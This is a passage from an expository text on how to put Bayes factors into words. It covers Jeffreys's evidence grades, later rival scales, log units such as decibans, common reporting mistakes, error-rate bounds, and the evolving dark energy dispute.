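This works because, under a uniform prior, the posterior density of $\tau$ is proportional to the evidence at that $\tau$. In the running example, the density at $\tau = 10$ would be about a tenth of the density at $\tau = 1$, which reproduces the tenfold change in the Bayes factor. The third step needs no further likelihood evaluations, because $\tau$ affects the data only through the prior on the mean. The method can vary several settings at once, but the density becomes harder to estimate with each added setting, so Bartoš and colleagues recommend varying only a few.

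## Putting a Bayes factor into words with the Jeffreys scale

Readers usually want to know whether a Bayes factor is large. In an appendix to *Theory of Probability*, Jeffreys sorted Bayes factors into six grades and described each in words. He wrote $K$ for the Bayes factor with the null hypothesis in the numerator, so a small $K$ is evidence against the null. The null hypothesis is the simpler of two nested models and fixes the new parameter at a value such as zero.

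The limits on $K$ and the quoted words in the table are Jeffreys's. The third column inverts $K$ to give the Bayes factor $B$ in favour of the richer model. The fourth gives the richer model's posterior probability, $B/(1+B)$, when the two models start at even odds.

| Grade | $K$, simpler model on top | $1/K$, richer model on top | Probability of the richer model, from even odds | Jeffreys's wording |
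|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 1 | below 1 | below 0.50 | "Null hypothesis supported" |
| 1 | 1 to $10^{-1/2}$ | 1 to 3.16 | 0.50 to 0.76 | "not worth more than a bare mention" |
| 2 | $10^{-1/2}$ to $10^{-1}$ | 3.16 to 10 | 0.76 to 0.91 | "substantial" |
| 3 | $10^{-1}$ to $10^{-3/2}$ | 10 to 31.6 | 0.91 to 0.97 | "strong" |
| 4 | $10^{-3/2}$ to $10^{-2}$ | 31.6 to 100 | 0.97 to 0.99 | "very strong" |
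| 5 | below $10^{-2}$ | above 100 | above 0.99 | "decisive" |

### Where the boundaries came from

The half-powers of ten are also the column headings of the look-up tables in the same appendix. For a given number of observations, the tables give how far an estimate must lie from the null value for $K$ to fall to each boundary. With nine yes-or-no observations, for example, $z^2$, the squared distance in standard errors, must reach 1.7 for $K = 1$, and 4.0, 6.3, 8.6 and 10.9 for the remaining boundaries. The steps are equal because $K$ contains the factor $e^{-z^2/2}$, so adding $\ln 10$, or about 2.3, to $z^2$ divides $K$ by $\sqrt{10}$.

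Jeffreys gave practical reasons for three of the boundaries. At $K = 10^{-1/2}$, the odds against the null hypothesis are about 3 to 1, which he thought "hardly worth mentioning in support of a new discovery". At $10^{-1}$ or below, he was strongly confident that a result would survive further investigation, and at $10^{-2}$ he was ready to reject the null hypothesis unconditionally. He saw no practical difference between odds much longer than 100 to 1, which is presumably why the grades stop there.

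All three reasons concern the posterior odds, which equal $K$ only because Jeffreys assumed even prior odds. Someone who starts at 9 to 1 for the null hypothesis and sees evidence against it at the lower edge of "strong" ends up close to even odds, with no reason to expect the discovery to hold up.

Jeffreys meant the grades to be approximate. He thought an error of a factor of 3 in $K$, almost the width of a whole grade, would seldom matter. He worried more about careless rounding of the data. An estimate from 200 observations printed as 5 ± 2 could have been rounded from 4.5 ± 2.5, which supports the null hypothesis, or from 5.5 ± 1.5, which is "very strong" evidence against it. He therefore condemned giving an uncertainty to one significant figure and recommended two.

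*Theory of Probability* appeared in 1939, with new editions in 1948 and 1961 and corrected reprints of the third edition in 1967 and 1983. The grades are the same in the second and third editions. Wagenmakers and Ly report that the second edition slightly changed the notation and partly adjusted and expanded the appendix tables. The grading plays no part in the book's main argument. In *Harold Jeffreys' Theory of Probability revisited*, Robert, Chopin and Rousseau (2008) point out that Jeffreys treats $K = 1$ as neutral in the main text but doesn't grade the values on either side of it.

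### Grading support for the simpler model

Jeffreys put all support for the null hypothesis in grade 0, whether $K$ is 2 or 2,000. Most people now use his verbal labels for evidence favouring either hypothesis. StatLect's *Jeffreys' scale*, an online reference page, gives a mirrored set of grades for Bayes factors below 1.

Two results from earlier sections can be called "strong" only under this extension, because both favour the simpler model and Jeffreys did not apply his words to that case. In the normal-mean test with a wide prior, the Bayes factor was 13.5 for the zero mean over the free mean. In the Mercury example, it was 28.6 for Einstein's theory over the "fudged" Newtonian one. The extension is reasonable because odds of 13.5 to 1 express the same degree of support whichever model they favour.

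However, support for a simpler model takes much more data to obtain. When a fair coin is tested against an unknown bias, seven heads in seven tosses give a Bayes factor of 16 for the unknown bias, which is "strong". Reaching 10 to 1 for the fair coin takes 160 tosses that split exactly evenly. Jeffreys made this comparison in 1938. A "decisive" grade takes only eleven heads in a row for a bias, but about 15,700 tosses with an exactly even split for a fair coin. A low grade for the simpler model may therefore mean only that the experiment was too small to produce a higher one.

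### How Jeffreys matched his grades to significance levels

Jeffreys compared his thresholds with the two familiar ones in conventional tests, p-values of 0.05 and 0.01. He wrote that users of these tests speak of the 5 per cent point much as he would speak of $K = 10^{-1/2}$, and of the 1 per cent point as he would of $K = 10^{-1}$. According to Wagenmakers and Ly, the comparison appears in all three editions. Jeffreys thought the two sets of thresholds were not very different for moderate numbers of observations.

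His approximate formula for testing an even chance,

$$K \approx \sqrt{\frac{2n}{\pi}}\;e^{-z^2/2},$$

gives a way to check the match. With 10 tosses, a result at the 5 per cent point gives a Bayes factor of 2.7 against the fair coin, and one at the 1 per cent point gives 10.9. These are close to the 3.16 and 10 he had in mind. With 100 tosses, the first result favours the fair coin by 1.2 to 1, and the second counts against it by only 3.5 to 1. With 1,000 tosses, the figures are 3.7 for the fair coin and 1.1 against it. For this test, then, the match is good only in small samples.

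The match also varies between tests. When Jeffreys tested whether a standard deviation had a suggested value, the 5 per cent point lay near $K = 1$, and $K$ fell to about 0.1 only at the 0.1 per cent point. There is no fixed conversion from p-values to his grades, so the correspondence he described is best used as a rough guide for readers familiar with the older tests.

Jeffreys also gave a working rule for the rare cases where the two methods give opposite results. If $K$ is above 1 but the p-value is below 0.01, the analyst should suspect correlated errors and test for them, because such a result is unlikely under either hypothesis if the errors are independent.

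### Later scales

Several later writers changed the boundaries, the words or both. Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, reduced the five grades for Bayes factors above 1 to four, with boundaries at 3, 20 and 150. Their lowest grade keeps Jeffreys's "bare mention", and the others are "positive", "strong" and "very strong". The boundaries are rounded values of $e$, $e^3$ and $e^5$, which correspond to 2, 6 and 10 on the scale of twice the natural logarithm.

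In a 2014 textbook for psychologists, Michael Lee and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers kept Jeffreys's structure but rounded 3.16 and 31.6 to 3 and 30. They also replaced most of the labels. According to StatLect, they thought "substantial" sounded too decisive and changed it to "moderate". Their lowest grade is "anecdotal" and their highest is "extreme".

Many cosmologists use the natural logarithm of the Bayes factor, with thresholds at 1, 2.5 and 5, which correspond to Bayes factors of 2.7, 12.2 and 148. They call the evidence "inconclusive" below 1, "weak" from 1 to 2.5, "moderate" from 2.5 to 5, and "strong" above 5.

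Forensic scientists grade likelihood ratios, which are Bayes factors between two fully specified accounts of how a trace came about. In 2009 the Association of Forensic Science Providers, which represents laboratories in Britain and Ireland, set out a scale with thresholds at 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and a million. Its labels, in ascending order, are "weak", "moderate", "moderately strong", "strong", "very strong" and "extremely strong".

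The table puts the five scales side by side. It rounds cutoffs that nearly coincide, so a Bayes factor close to 3, 12, 30 or 150 needs checking against the exact figures above.

| Bayes factor | Probability from even odds | Jeffreys | Lee and Wagenmakers | Kass and Raftery | Cosmologists | Forensic scientists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 0.50 to 0.75 | bare mention | anecdotal | bare mention | inconclusive | weak |
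| 3 to 10 | 0.75 to 0.91 | substantial | moderate | positive | weak | weak |
| 10 to 12 | 0.91 to 0.92 | strong | strong | positive | weak | moderate |
| 12 to 20 | 0.92 to 0.95 | strong | strong | positive | moderate | moderate |
| 20 to 30 | 0.95 to 0.97 | strong | strong | strong | moderate | moderate |
| 30 to 100 | 0.97 to 0.990 | very strong | very strong | strong | moderate | moderate |
| 100 to 150 | 0.990 to 0.993 | decisive | extreme | strong | moderate | moderately strong |
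| 150 to 1,000 | 0.993 to 0.999 | decisive | extreme | very strong | strong | moderately strong |
| above 1,000 | above 0.999 | decisive | extreme | very strong | strong | strong or higher |

Different scales can give the same Bayes factor very different labels. The 13.5 from the normal-mean test is "strong" on the Jeffreys scale, "positive" on the Kass and Raftery scale and "moderate" on the scale cosmologists use. The 28.6 from the Mercury example is "strong" on the first two scales but "moderate" on the third. The widest gap among the earlier examples is for the falling ball, where the Bayes factor of about 120 for the quadratic law over the cubic one is "decisive" on the Jeffreys scale but "moderate" on the cosmologists' scale.

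The same word can also cover different Bayes factors on different scales. "Moderate" means 3 to 10 for Lee and Wagenmakers but 12 to 148 for cosmologists, and "strong" begins at 10, 20, 148 or 1,000, depending on the scale. Readers therefore learn very little from a verbal grade unless they know which scale it comes from.

The forensic cut-offs are much higher partly because the prior odds in a criminal case can be very low. Good notes in *Weight of Evidence* that the initial probability of guilt is much smaller if the accused could be anyone in the world than if they are known to live in the village where the crime took place. If the prior probability is 1 in 10,000, even a Bayes factor of 1,000 raises it only to about 9 per cent.

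### Decibans, bits and natural logarithms

Many papers report the logarithm of the Bayes factor, which Good calls the weight of evidence. Its advantage is that multiplication becomes addition:

$$\text{log posterior odds} = \text{log prior odds} + \text{weight of evidence}.$$

In 1936 Jeffreys called the logarithm of the Bayes factor, also known as the weight of evidence, "support". He dropped the word in his 1939 book, where he always assumed even prior odds, so the weight of evidence equalled the log posterior odds.

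The oldest unit, the ban, comes from Alan Turing's wartime work, in which he used weights of evidence to help decipher German Enigma messages. He named it after Banbury, the town that supplied the large sheets of paper his method required. The ban is used with logarithms to base ten, and a deciban is a tenth of a ban. Etz and Wagenmakers recount that Turing called the Bayes factor the "factor", and that the present name comes from Good, his statistical assistant.

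A deciban multiplies the odds by about 5/4. I. J. Good thought this was roughly the smallest weight of evidence a person can perceive, just as a decibel is about the smallest audible difference in loudness. Jeffreys's boundaries are exactly 5 decibans apart.

Good's example of a loaded die shows how the addition works. Suppose the die is either fair or shows a six one third of the time. Each six doubles the odds that it is loaded, which adds 3 decibans. Any other number multiplies the odds by 4/5, which subtracts 1 deciban. Five sixes in ten rolls therefore give $15 - 5 = 10$ decibans, a Bayes factor of about 10 for the loaded die (10.5 without rounding to whole decibans).

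Separate scores can simply be added only if both models are fully specified. When comparing the fair coin with the unknown bias, a single toss gives a Bayes factor of 1, or 0 decibans. Scoring every toss with the original uniform prior and adding the results would therefore give 0 after any number of tosses, even if all of them were heads. The correct calculation updates the prior after each toss, so a second head in a row slightly favours the unknown-bias model.

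The other common units are the bit (base two, equal to 3.01 decibans), the natural logarithm, and twice the natural logarithm. The last matches the usual scale of the BIC, so a difference of 6 between two models' BICs corresponds to a Bayes factor of roughly 20.

| Bayes factor | Log to base ten | Decibans | Bits | Natural log | Twice the natural log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.16 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 1.66 | 1.15 | 2.30 |
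| 10 | 1.00 | 10.0 | 3.32 | 2.30 | 4.61 |
| 13.5 | 1.13 | 11.3 | 3.75 | 2.60 | 5.21 |
| 28.6 | 1.46 | 14.6 | 4.84 | 3.35 | 6.71 |
| 31.6 | 1.50 | 15.0 | 4.98 | 3.45 | 6.91 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 20.0 | 6.64 | 4.61 | 9.21 |

### Common mistakes

Log Bayes factors are reported in several units, so it is easy to read one in the wrong base. A "log Bayes factor of 3" is a Bayes factor of 20 in natural logs, 1,000 in base ten, 8 in bits and 4.5 if the writer has doubled the natural log. The mistake can change the grade even when the logarithm is small. In the dark energy comparison described earlier, the natural log Bayes factor for the extended model was −0.57. That is a Bayes factor of 1.8 to 1 in favour of constant dark energy, which is worth no more than a bare mention. If −0.57 were misread as a base-ten logarithm, the Bayes factor would appear to be 3.7 to 1, which is graded "substantial".

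Software can introduce the same error. The *interpret_bf* function in effectsize, a package for the statistical language R, turns Bayes factors into words and assumes that the input is a plain ratio unless the user specifies otherwise. If someone enters 3.35, the natural log of 28.6, it returns "moderate" instead of "strong", the correct label under its default rules.

Another mistake is to invert the ratio. Jeffreys's $K$ has the null hypothesis in the numerator, but many programs and papers put the richer model there, so a value of 0.07 may be strong evidence for either one. Even specialists make this mistake, as Campbell and Gustafson did in their coin formula.

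When the simpler of two nested models has no free parameters, the likelihoods can show which model a reported Bayes factor favours. The simpler model's evidence equals its likelihood, and the richer model's evidence cannot exceed its maximum likelihood. The Bayes factor for the richer model therefore cannot exceed the ratio of its maximum likelihood to the simpler model's likelihood. In the normal-mean test that ratio is 7.4, so a reported Bayes factor of 13.5 must favour the zero mean.

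Writers also often credit Jeffreys with words and cutoffs that came later. The default rules in effectsize are named "jeffreys1961" and cite the third edition of his book, but they use Lee and Wagenmakers's cutoffs at 3 and 30 and their labels "anecdotal", "moderate" and "extreme". Grossmann uses nearly the same labels in an online note and attributes them to Jeffreys with the remark "tradition has it". Some astronomy papers give cutoffs in natural logarithms and describe them as a slightly modified Jeffreys scale. StatLect gives Jeffreys's lowest grade as "barely worth mentioning", which is a paraphrase.

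Rounding 3.16 to 3 rarely matters, since Jeffreys was content with much larger errors. The natural-log version is a more serious problem, because a Bayes factor of 120 can be "decisive" in one paper and "moderate" in another, even though both cite "the Jeffreys scale". Writers can avoid this confusion by citing whoever proposed the thresholds and labels they use.

### Reporting a result

A useful report starts with the Bayes factor and identifies the model in the numerator. It also gives the prior on any parameter that only one model has, and shows how much the Bayes factor changes across reasonable priors. The verbal grade comes after the number, with the name of the scale.

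If a computer estimated the evidence, the numerical error belongs in the report as well. For example, an error of 0.42 in the natural log would turn 13.5 into a range from about 9 to 20, which runs from "substantial" to "strong" on Jeffreys's scale. The normal-mean test has an exact formula, so its result needs no such error:

With a normal prior on the free mean, centred on zero with standard deviation 10, the data are 13.5 times as probable under the zero-mean model as under the free-mean model (natural log 2.60). This is "strong" evidence for the zero-mean model on Jeffreys's scale. The Bayes factor falls to 1.39 if the prior standard deviation is 1, and the data favour the free-mean model if that standard deviation is below 0.70.

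## Judging whether the verbal label can be trusted

A label such as "strong" is useful only if strong evidence rarely favours the wrong model. Probability theory guarantees this under certain assumptions about the priors. Real analyses often break those assumptions, as in the current dispute over dark energy, where nobody knows how wide a prior should be.

### A limit on how often the evidence misleads

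Suppose that the simpler model $M_0$ is true, and put the richer model $M_1$ on top of the Bayes factor. Let $S$ be the set of all data sets for which $B_{10}$ is at least $k$. Each of them is at least $k$ times as probable under $M_1$ as under $M_0$, so

$$P(B_{10} \ge k \mid M_0) = \sum_{D \in S} P(D \mid M_0) \;\le\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{D \in S} P(D \mid M_1) \;\le\; \frac{1}{k}.$$

The last step holds because the probabilities that $M_1$ gives to all possible data sets sum to one (or integrate to one, for continuous data). If the simpler model is true, the chance of a Bayes factor of 10 or more against it is therefore at most 10 per cent, and of 100 or more at most 1 per cent.

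The actual figures are often much lower. In 20 tosses of a fair coin, a Bayes factor of at least 10 in favour of an unknown bias requires at least 16 tosses to land the same way, which happens 1.2 per cent of the time. A "decisive" result requires at least 18, which happens 0.04 per cent of the time.

The limit still holds if an experimenter computes the Bayes factor after every toss and stops as soon as it reaches $k$. Every sequence that ends this way is at least $k$ times as probable under $M_1$, and at most one of them can occur, so the same sum applies. In a conventional test, by contrast, someone who computes a p-value after every measurement and stops when it falls below 0.05 will eventually reject a true hypothesis if they can keep measuring for long enough.

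### Why the true model wins on average

MacKay's result that the true model has the highest expected log evidence, mentioned earlier, follows from the inequality $\ln x \le x - 1$. Let $T$ be the model that generates the data and $M$ any other model. Summing over the data sets that $T$ can produce,

$$\sum_D P(D \mid T)\,\ln\frac{P(D \mid T)}{P(D \mid M)} \;\ge\; \sum_D P(D \mid T)\left(1 - \frac{P(D \mid M)}{P(D \mid T)}\right) = 1 - \sum_D P(D \mid M) \;\ge\; 0.$$

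The left side is the true model's average lead in log evidence. It is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, this time between two models' predictions for the data, and it is zero only if the predictions are identical. In *On Model Selection in Cosmology*, Kerscher and Weller (2019) use the same measure to calculate how far each fitted model's prediction for one new observation lies from the true distribution. They recommend ranking models that way instead of by Bayes factors.

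In the normal-mean test with 100 measurements, $\sigma = 1$ and $\tau = 1$, the log evidence for the zero-mean model is on average 1.81 higher than for the free-mean model when the true mean is zero. This corresponds to a Bayes factor of about 6, but a single data set can still favour the free-mean model.

### What the proofs assume about the priors

In both proofs, the prior is part of the model, so "the free-mean model is true" means that the mean was drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\tau$. In a real experiment the mean is one fixed number, and the prior may put very little weight near it.

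If the true mean is 0.1, the zero-mean model is false, but with $\tau = 1$ its log evidence is on average 1.32 higher than the free-mean model's, a factor of 3.7. The free-mean model has the higher expected log evidence only if the true mean is more than about 0.19 from zero. This does not contradict the proof, because a mean of 0.1 is unusually small for a prior that wide.

If the simpler model has no free parameters, the $1/k$ limit on evidence wrongly favouring the richer model holds for any prior on the richer model, as long as the analyst fixed that prior without using the data. The limit on evidence wrongly favouring the simpler model holds only on average over that prior and can fail badly for particular parameter values.

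### Finding the error rates by simulation

Simulated data give the error rates for a particular experiment:

1. Choose a true situation, such as a mean of 0.1.
2. Simulate a data set of the planned size.
3. Compute the Bayes factor with the priors intended for the real analysis.
4. Repeat many times and count how often each grade occurs.
5. Do the same for other true situations, including parameter values drawn from the prior.

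Estimating an error rate of 1 per cent to within a tenth of its value takes about 10,000 repeats, which requires a lot of computing time if each evidence takes hours to compute. For the normal mean, the formula gives the long-run frequencies directly. The table uses 100 measurements, $\sigma = 1$ and $\tau = 1$, and the threshold is 3.16, Jeffreys's lower limit for "substantial" evidence.

| True mean | 3.16 or more for the zero mean | In between | 3.16 or more for the free mean |
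|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87% | 12% | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 32% | 42% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 0.03% | 0.9% | 99% |
| Drawn from the prior | 12% | 9% | 79% |

Substantial evidence against a zero mean is rare when the mean is zero. When the mean is 0.1, 70 per cent of experiments give substantial evidence for the wrong model, more than twice the $1/k$ limit of 32 per cent. The rate in the last row, which is averaged over the prior, stays within the limit.

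The table shows that the planned experiment is unsuitable for a researcher who cares about effects as small as 0.1. Taking 1,000 measurements lowers the error rate from 70 per cent to about 16 per cent. Keeping 100 measurements and narrowing $\tau$ to 0.2 removes the error, because the Bayes factor for the zero mean can then never exceed 2.24, but it also means that the experiment can no longer provide substantial evidence for a mean of zero.

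Simulation also checks the calculation. If half the simulated data sets come from each model, then among those with a Bayes factor close to 10, about ten in every eleven should come from the favoured model. A clearly different proportion indicates a mistake in the code or a poor estimate of the evidence.

### A test that seemed to discredit the scale

Nesseris and García-Bellido (2013) concluded in *Is the Jeffreys' scale a reliable tool for Bayesian model comparison* that it is not. They simulated 31 noisy points from the curve $0.25 + (x - 0.25)\,e^{-0.5x^2}$ and fitted polynomials with different numbers of coefficients. They expected the evidence to rule out a 14-parameter polynomial when compared with a 4-parameter one, but the log Bayes factor for the smaller polynomial was only 1.2, or 3.3 to 1. With wider priors, polynomials with 4 and 10 parameters tied.

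The true curve also lost heavily to polynomials with around ten parameters. Nesseris and García-Bellido concluded that fixed thresholds lead to both rejecting true models and keeping false ones. They stress that their objection is to the thresholds, not the Bayes factor. They used Kass and Raftery's thresholds, but the objection would apply equally to Jeffreys's.

The priors explain much of this result. In the 4-against-14 comparison, each coefficient had a uniform prior centred on its best-fitting value, with a total width of three fitted standard errors. Averaging a bell-shaped likelihood over that range gives

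$$\frac{1}{3}\int_{-1.5}^{1.5} e^{-t^2/2}\,dt = 0.72,$$

so an extra parameter multiplies the evidence by 0.72 before any gain in fit. On the log scale it costs 0.32. A useless parameter improves the best-fit log likelihood by 0.5 on average, simply by fitting noise, so the evidence tends to rise when someone adds one.

With ten useless parameters whose estimates are independent, the evidence would favour the larger model in 78 per cent of data sets. It would do so "decisively" in 11 per cent, although the proof above allows at most 1 per cent. The proof does not apply because these priors depend on the data, which makes the larger model's probabilities for all possible data sets add up to more than one.

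The coefficients of a polynomial are strongly correlated, so the penalty in the actual test was larger than 0.72 per parameter. This may be why the smaller polynomial was still favoured. A second test used data from a parabola, but it adds little because the paper reports inconsistent log Bayes factors for 4 against 14 parameters, about 1 in the analysis and about 5.5 in the conclusions.

The test therefore shows that labels are unreliable when the priors come from the fit, but not that they are unreliable when the priors are fixed in advance. A low grade was also a fair description of 3.3 to 1, which favours the smaller polynomial without ruling out the larger one. Nesseris and García-Bellido are more convincing when they point out that a Bayes factor may change greatly under reasonable changes of prior, and that the scale does not reflect this.

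### What a p-value can support

Readers often judge a Bayes factor against the p-value from the same data. A simple bound limits how far apart the two can be in one direction. If the null hypothesis is true, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If it is false, small p-values are more likely, and a convenient family of densities for them is $\xi p^{\xi - 1}$, with $\xi$ between 0 and 1. Choosing the $\xi$ that makes the observed p-value most probable gives $\xi = -1/\ln p$, and the Bayes factor against the null hypothesis is then

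$$B_{10} \le \frac{1}{-e\,p \ln p} \qquad \text{for } p < 1/e.$$

Ong and colleagues credit this bound to Thomas Sellke and others. The table applies it to several p-values and lists the highest possible grade on the Jeffreys scale for each.

| p-value | Standard deviations | Largest Bayes factor against the null | Highest possible grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.96 | 2.5 | bare mention |
| 0.01 | 2.58 | 8.0 | substantial |
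| 0.005 | 2.81 | 13.9 | strong |
| 0.001 | 3.29 | 53 | very strong |
| 0.0001 | 3.89 | 400 | decisive |

A result that is just significant at the 5 per cent level is therefore worth no more than a bare mention on the Jeffreys scale. The figure of 2.5 is close to Berger and Sellke's limit of 2.4, and neither applies to a prior placed entirely on the observed value. The bound sets no minimum for the Bayes factor, so the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox can still arise.

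### Unlikely hypotheses and long searches

A "decisive" Bayes factor can still leave a hypothesis improbable. If the prior odds were 1 to 1,000, a Bayes factor of 100 raises them to 1 to 10, a probability of about 9 per cent.

Odds this low are common when researchers search through many models. Suppose they compare a simple model with 1,000 alternatives, all of them false. Under the $1/k$ limit, each alternative has at most a 1 per cent chance of reaching a Bayes factor of 100, so up to ten, on average, could look "decisive" by luck. Reporting only the best of them, with its label, would be misleading.

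The remedy is to divide the prior probability equally among the alternatives. If together they are as probable as the simple model, each has prior odds of 1 to 1,000, as in the case just described. The Bayes factor for "one of the alternatives is true" is then the average of the 1,000 separate factors. If the best is 100 and the others average 0.1, this average is 0.2, or 5 to 1 in favour of the simple model. The $1/k$ limit applies to the average but not to the largest of the 1,000 factors.

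Ong and colleagues faced a similar problem when they looked for conflicts between cosmological data sets. They examined 248 combinations of models and data and treated a conflict as significant only above 2.88 standard deviations. At that threshold, 248 independent tests would produce one false alarm on average. Many of the combinations share data, so the tests are not independent and the threshold is only a guide.

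### The dispute over evolving dark energy

According to *ΛCDM in a courtroom* (2026), a supernova sample from the Dark Energy Survey (DES), combined with other data, favoured evolving dark energy by 2.5 standard deviations in early 2024. In 2025 the DESI team combined that sample with measurements of 14 million galaxies and of the cosmic microwave background, the Big Bang's afterglow, and the preference rose to 4.2 standard deviations.

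The extended model describes dark energy by the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, which is always −1 if dark energy is constant. One extra parameter, $w_0$, is the ratio today, and the other, $w_a$, sets how much it has changed. Ong, Yallup and Handley (2025), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Evidence for Evolving Dark Energy*, computed Bayes factors for the data combinations that the DESI team had analysed, using the wide uniform priors described earlier for both parameters. The table lists their results beside DESI's, along with the penalty, which is the gain in best fit divided by the Bayes factor for evolving dark energy.

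| Supernovae added to DESI and the microwave background | DESI's significance (standard deviations) | Gain in best fit | Bayes factor | Penalty | Jeffreys's label | Cosmologists' label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 520 | 1.8 for constant | 900 | bare mention | inconclusive |
| Pantheon+ | 2.8 | 210 | 5.5 for constant | 1,200 | substantial | weak |
| Union3 | 3.8 | 6,000 | 3.9 for evolving | 1,500 | substantial | weak |
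| DES, original calibration | 4.2 | 36,000 | 28 for evolving | 1,300 | strong | moderate |

The penalty is roughly 1,000 in every row. The Bayes factors look so much weaker than the quoted significance because the significance depends on the gain in fit and the number of extra parameters, but not on the prior ranges. Even a gain of 520 is smaller than the penalty for two parameters with such wide prior ranges.

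*Supernovae Unite* (Camilleri, Lee and colleagues, 2026) merged the Pantheon+ and DES samples into one catalogue of 2,884 likely supernovae. Combined with DESI, DES and microwave background data, the catalogue gave a preference of 3.3 standard deviations for evolving dark energy but a Bayes factor of only 1.55. The priors ran from −3 to −0.4 for $w_0$ and from −3 to 2 for $w_a$, an area of $2.6 \times 5 = 13$. The published error bars and their correlation imply an effective posterior area of $2\pi/315 = 0.020$, so the Occam factor is about 1/650. Evolving dark energy improves the best-fit likelihood by a factor of about 900, which gives an estimated Bayes factor of $900/650$, or about 1.4, close to the published 1.55.

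The Bayes factor depends heavily on the prior area. With the wider ranges of Ong and colleagues, which have an area of 20, it would fall from 1.55 to about 1, which favours neither model. An area of 2, for example with $w_0$ between −1.5 and −0.5 and $w_a$ between −1.5 and 0.5, would raise it to 10, which is "strong" on the Jeffreys scale. Anyone who proposed that narrower prior now would be choosing it after seeing the data.

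Trimming a prior to fit the data is legitimate as a check on how much the prior volume could affect the result. *Does DESI prefer Damped Oscillating Dark Energy over Cosmological constant?* did this for a different model of changing dark energy. The log evidence rose by only 0.1 for some combinations of data, but by about 1.0 for one that included a separate measurement of the present expansion rate.

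The Bayes factor also depends on the description of dark energy. *Dynamical Dark Energy in light of the DESI DR2 Baryonic Acoustic Oscillations* (2025) let the pressure ratio vary more freely, though its prior still limited the variation. With DESI and the Union3 supernovae, the log Bayes factor for changing dark energy was 3.3 ± 0.7, or about 27 to 1. With Pantheon+ it was 1.4 ± 0.7, or about 4 to 1.

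Even the same supernovae can give opposite results. *The Dark Energy Survey Supernova Program* (2025), which recalibrated the DES sample, reports odds of 5 to 1 for evolving dark energy and a significance of 3.2 standard deviations, compared with the earlier odds of 1.35 to 1 for constant dark energy. Ong and colleagues attribute the difference to their broader priors, the additional microwave background data in the DES analysis, and software settings.

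Ong and colleagues also use the p-value bound to convert their Bayes factors into standard deviations. They convert a factor of 28 to 3.07 standard deviations, treat this as an upper limit, and contrast it with DESI's 4.2. But 3.07 is a lower limit, because no prior covered by the bound can produce a factor of 28 from a less significant result. At 4.2 standard deviations, the most favourable such prior would give a factor of about 1,300. The gap between 3.07 and 4.2 reflects the width of their prior and does not by itself suggest that DESI overstated its result.

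The quoted significances are approximate too. Ong and colleagues checked the usual p-value formula for DESI's galaxy data alone by simulating a million data sets with constant dark energy. The formula gave 0.093, and the simulations gave 0.066. They did not repeat the check with the microwave background included because it would have taken too much computation. Approximate scores can mislead more seriously. *Cosmological constraints from the DESI DR1 Bispectrum Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026) found a "strong" preference for evolving dark energy using the deviance information criterion, which applies a rough penalty for complexity. The paper notes that the full evidence, computed for similar data, showed no such preference, and suggests that the rough penalty may be too small.

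Neither kind of figure allows for unrecognised errors in the data, which are now central to the dispute. Efstathiou (2026), in *A precise test of the ΛCDM cosmology with baryon acoustic oscillations*, left the microwave background out of the fit and found a preference for evolving dark energy of 1.6 standard deviations with the merged supernova catalogue and 2.0 with the recalibrated DES sample. Removing the nearest supernovae from the DES sample reduced the latter figure to 0.25. He argues that an error of about 0.01 magnitudes, roughly 1 per cent in brightness, between near and distant supernovae could imitate evolving dark energy, as could small errors in the microwave background analysis. He sees no compelling case that dark energy evolves.

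There are also reasons to take the signal seriously. Camilleri and colleagues report that better estimates of the masses of the supernovae's host galaxies raised the preference with Pantheon+ from 2.8 to 3.2 standard deviations and lowered it with Union3 from 3.8 to 3.4. The catalogues now agree much better than they did in 2025. *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* (2026) found a preference of 2.6 standard deviations without using supernovae, so supernova calibration cannot be the whole explanation. In *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026), the astrophysicist Catherine Heymans says she is "very convinced about the result".

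With the priors cosmologists have used, the two most recent supernova analyses give Bayes factors of 1.55 and about 5 for evolving dark energy. Neither is above "substantial" on the Jeffreys scale. These low figures are a weak reason to believe that dark energy is constant, because a moderately narrower prior would have favoured evolution more clearly.

### Whether to keep the labels

Dark energy studies give good reasons to drop verbal labels. The DES team called its odds of 5 to 1 "weak", following the cosmologists' scale, while Jeffreys would have called them "substantial". Camilleri and colleagues describe their odds of 1.55 to 1 as a "weak preference" in their summary, although these odds are inconclusive on the scale they adopt. A reader who remembers only the word cannot recover the odds. Ong and colleagues say it is best to quote the betting odds and let readers decide whether they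 would take the bet.

A model favoured by "decisive" evidence can still be ten times less probable than its rival if it was found through a long search and so had low prior odds. The label can therefore wrongly suggest that the question is closed. The grades also have sharp boundaries, so a slightly wider prior can change "strong" to "substantial" with the same data.

Verbal labels are still useful because many readers don't know what odds of 5 to 1 mean in research, and without an agreed scale, authors often choose their own adjectives. Readers might have taken the 3.2 standard deviations in the DES paper for a near-discovery, but the paper warned against that interpretation by printing the word "weak" beside the odds. A scale chosen before the analysis also makes it harder to describe a welcome result more generously than an unwelcome one.

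An unsuitable prior, an unreported search or a calibration error distorts the Bayes factor and its label equally, so dropping the labels would not solve the most serious problems described in this section. Labels do the most harm when they replace the odds or when a field uses several scales. In cosmology, where "weak" and "substantial" can describe the same result, the odds and the prior ranges are clearer without a label. In a field with one established scale, a label printed after the odds does little harm and helps newcomers.

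## Deciding what follows when one model has more evidence

Even when the Bayes factor is large, the priors are defensible and the computation is sound, a reader needs a further assumption to conclude that the favoured model is more probable than its rival, that it will predict new data better, or that the result supports a general preference for simple theories.

### When more evidence makes a model more probable

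The fair-coin model gives any particular sequence of 20 tosses a probability of $1/2^{20}$. Jaynes's "Sure Thing" hypothesis, that the tosses had to come out exactly as they did, gives the observed sequence a probability of 1. The Bayes factor for the Sure Thing over the fair coin is therefore 1,048,576, far above the threshold for "decisive" evidence on the Jeffreys scale.

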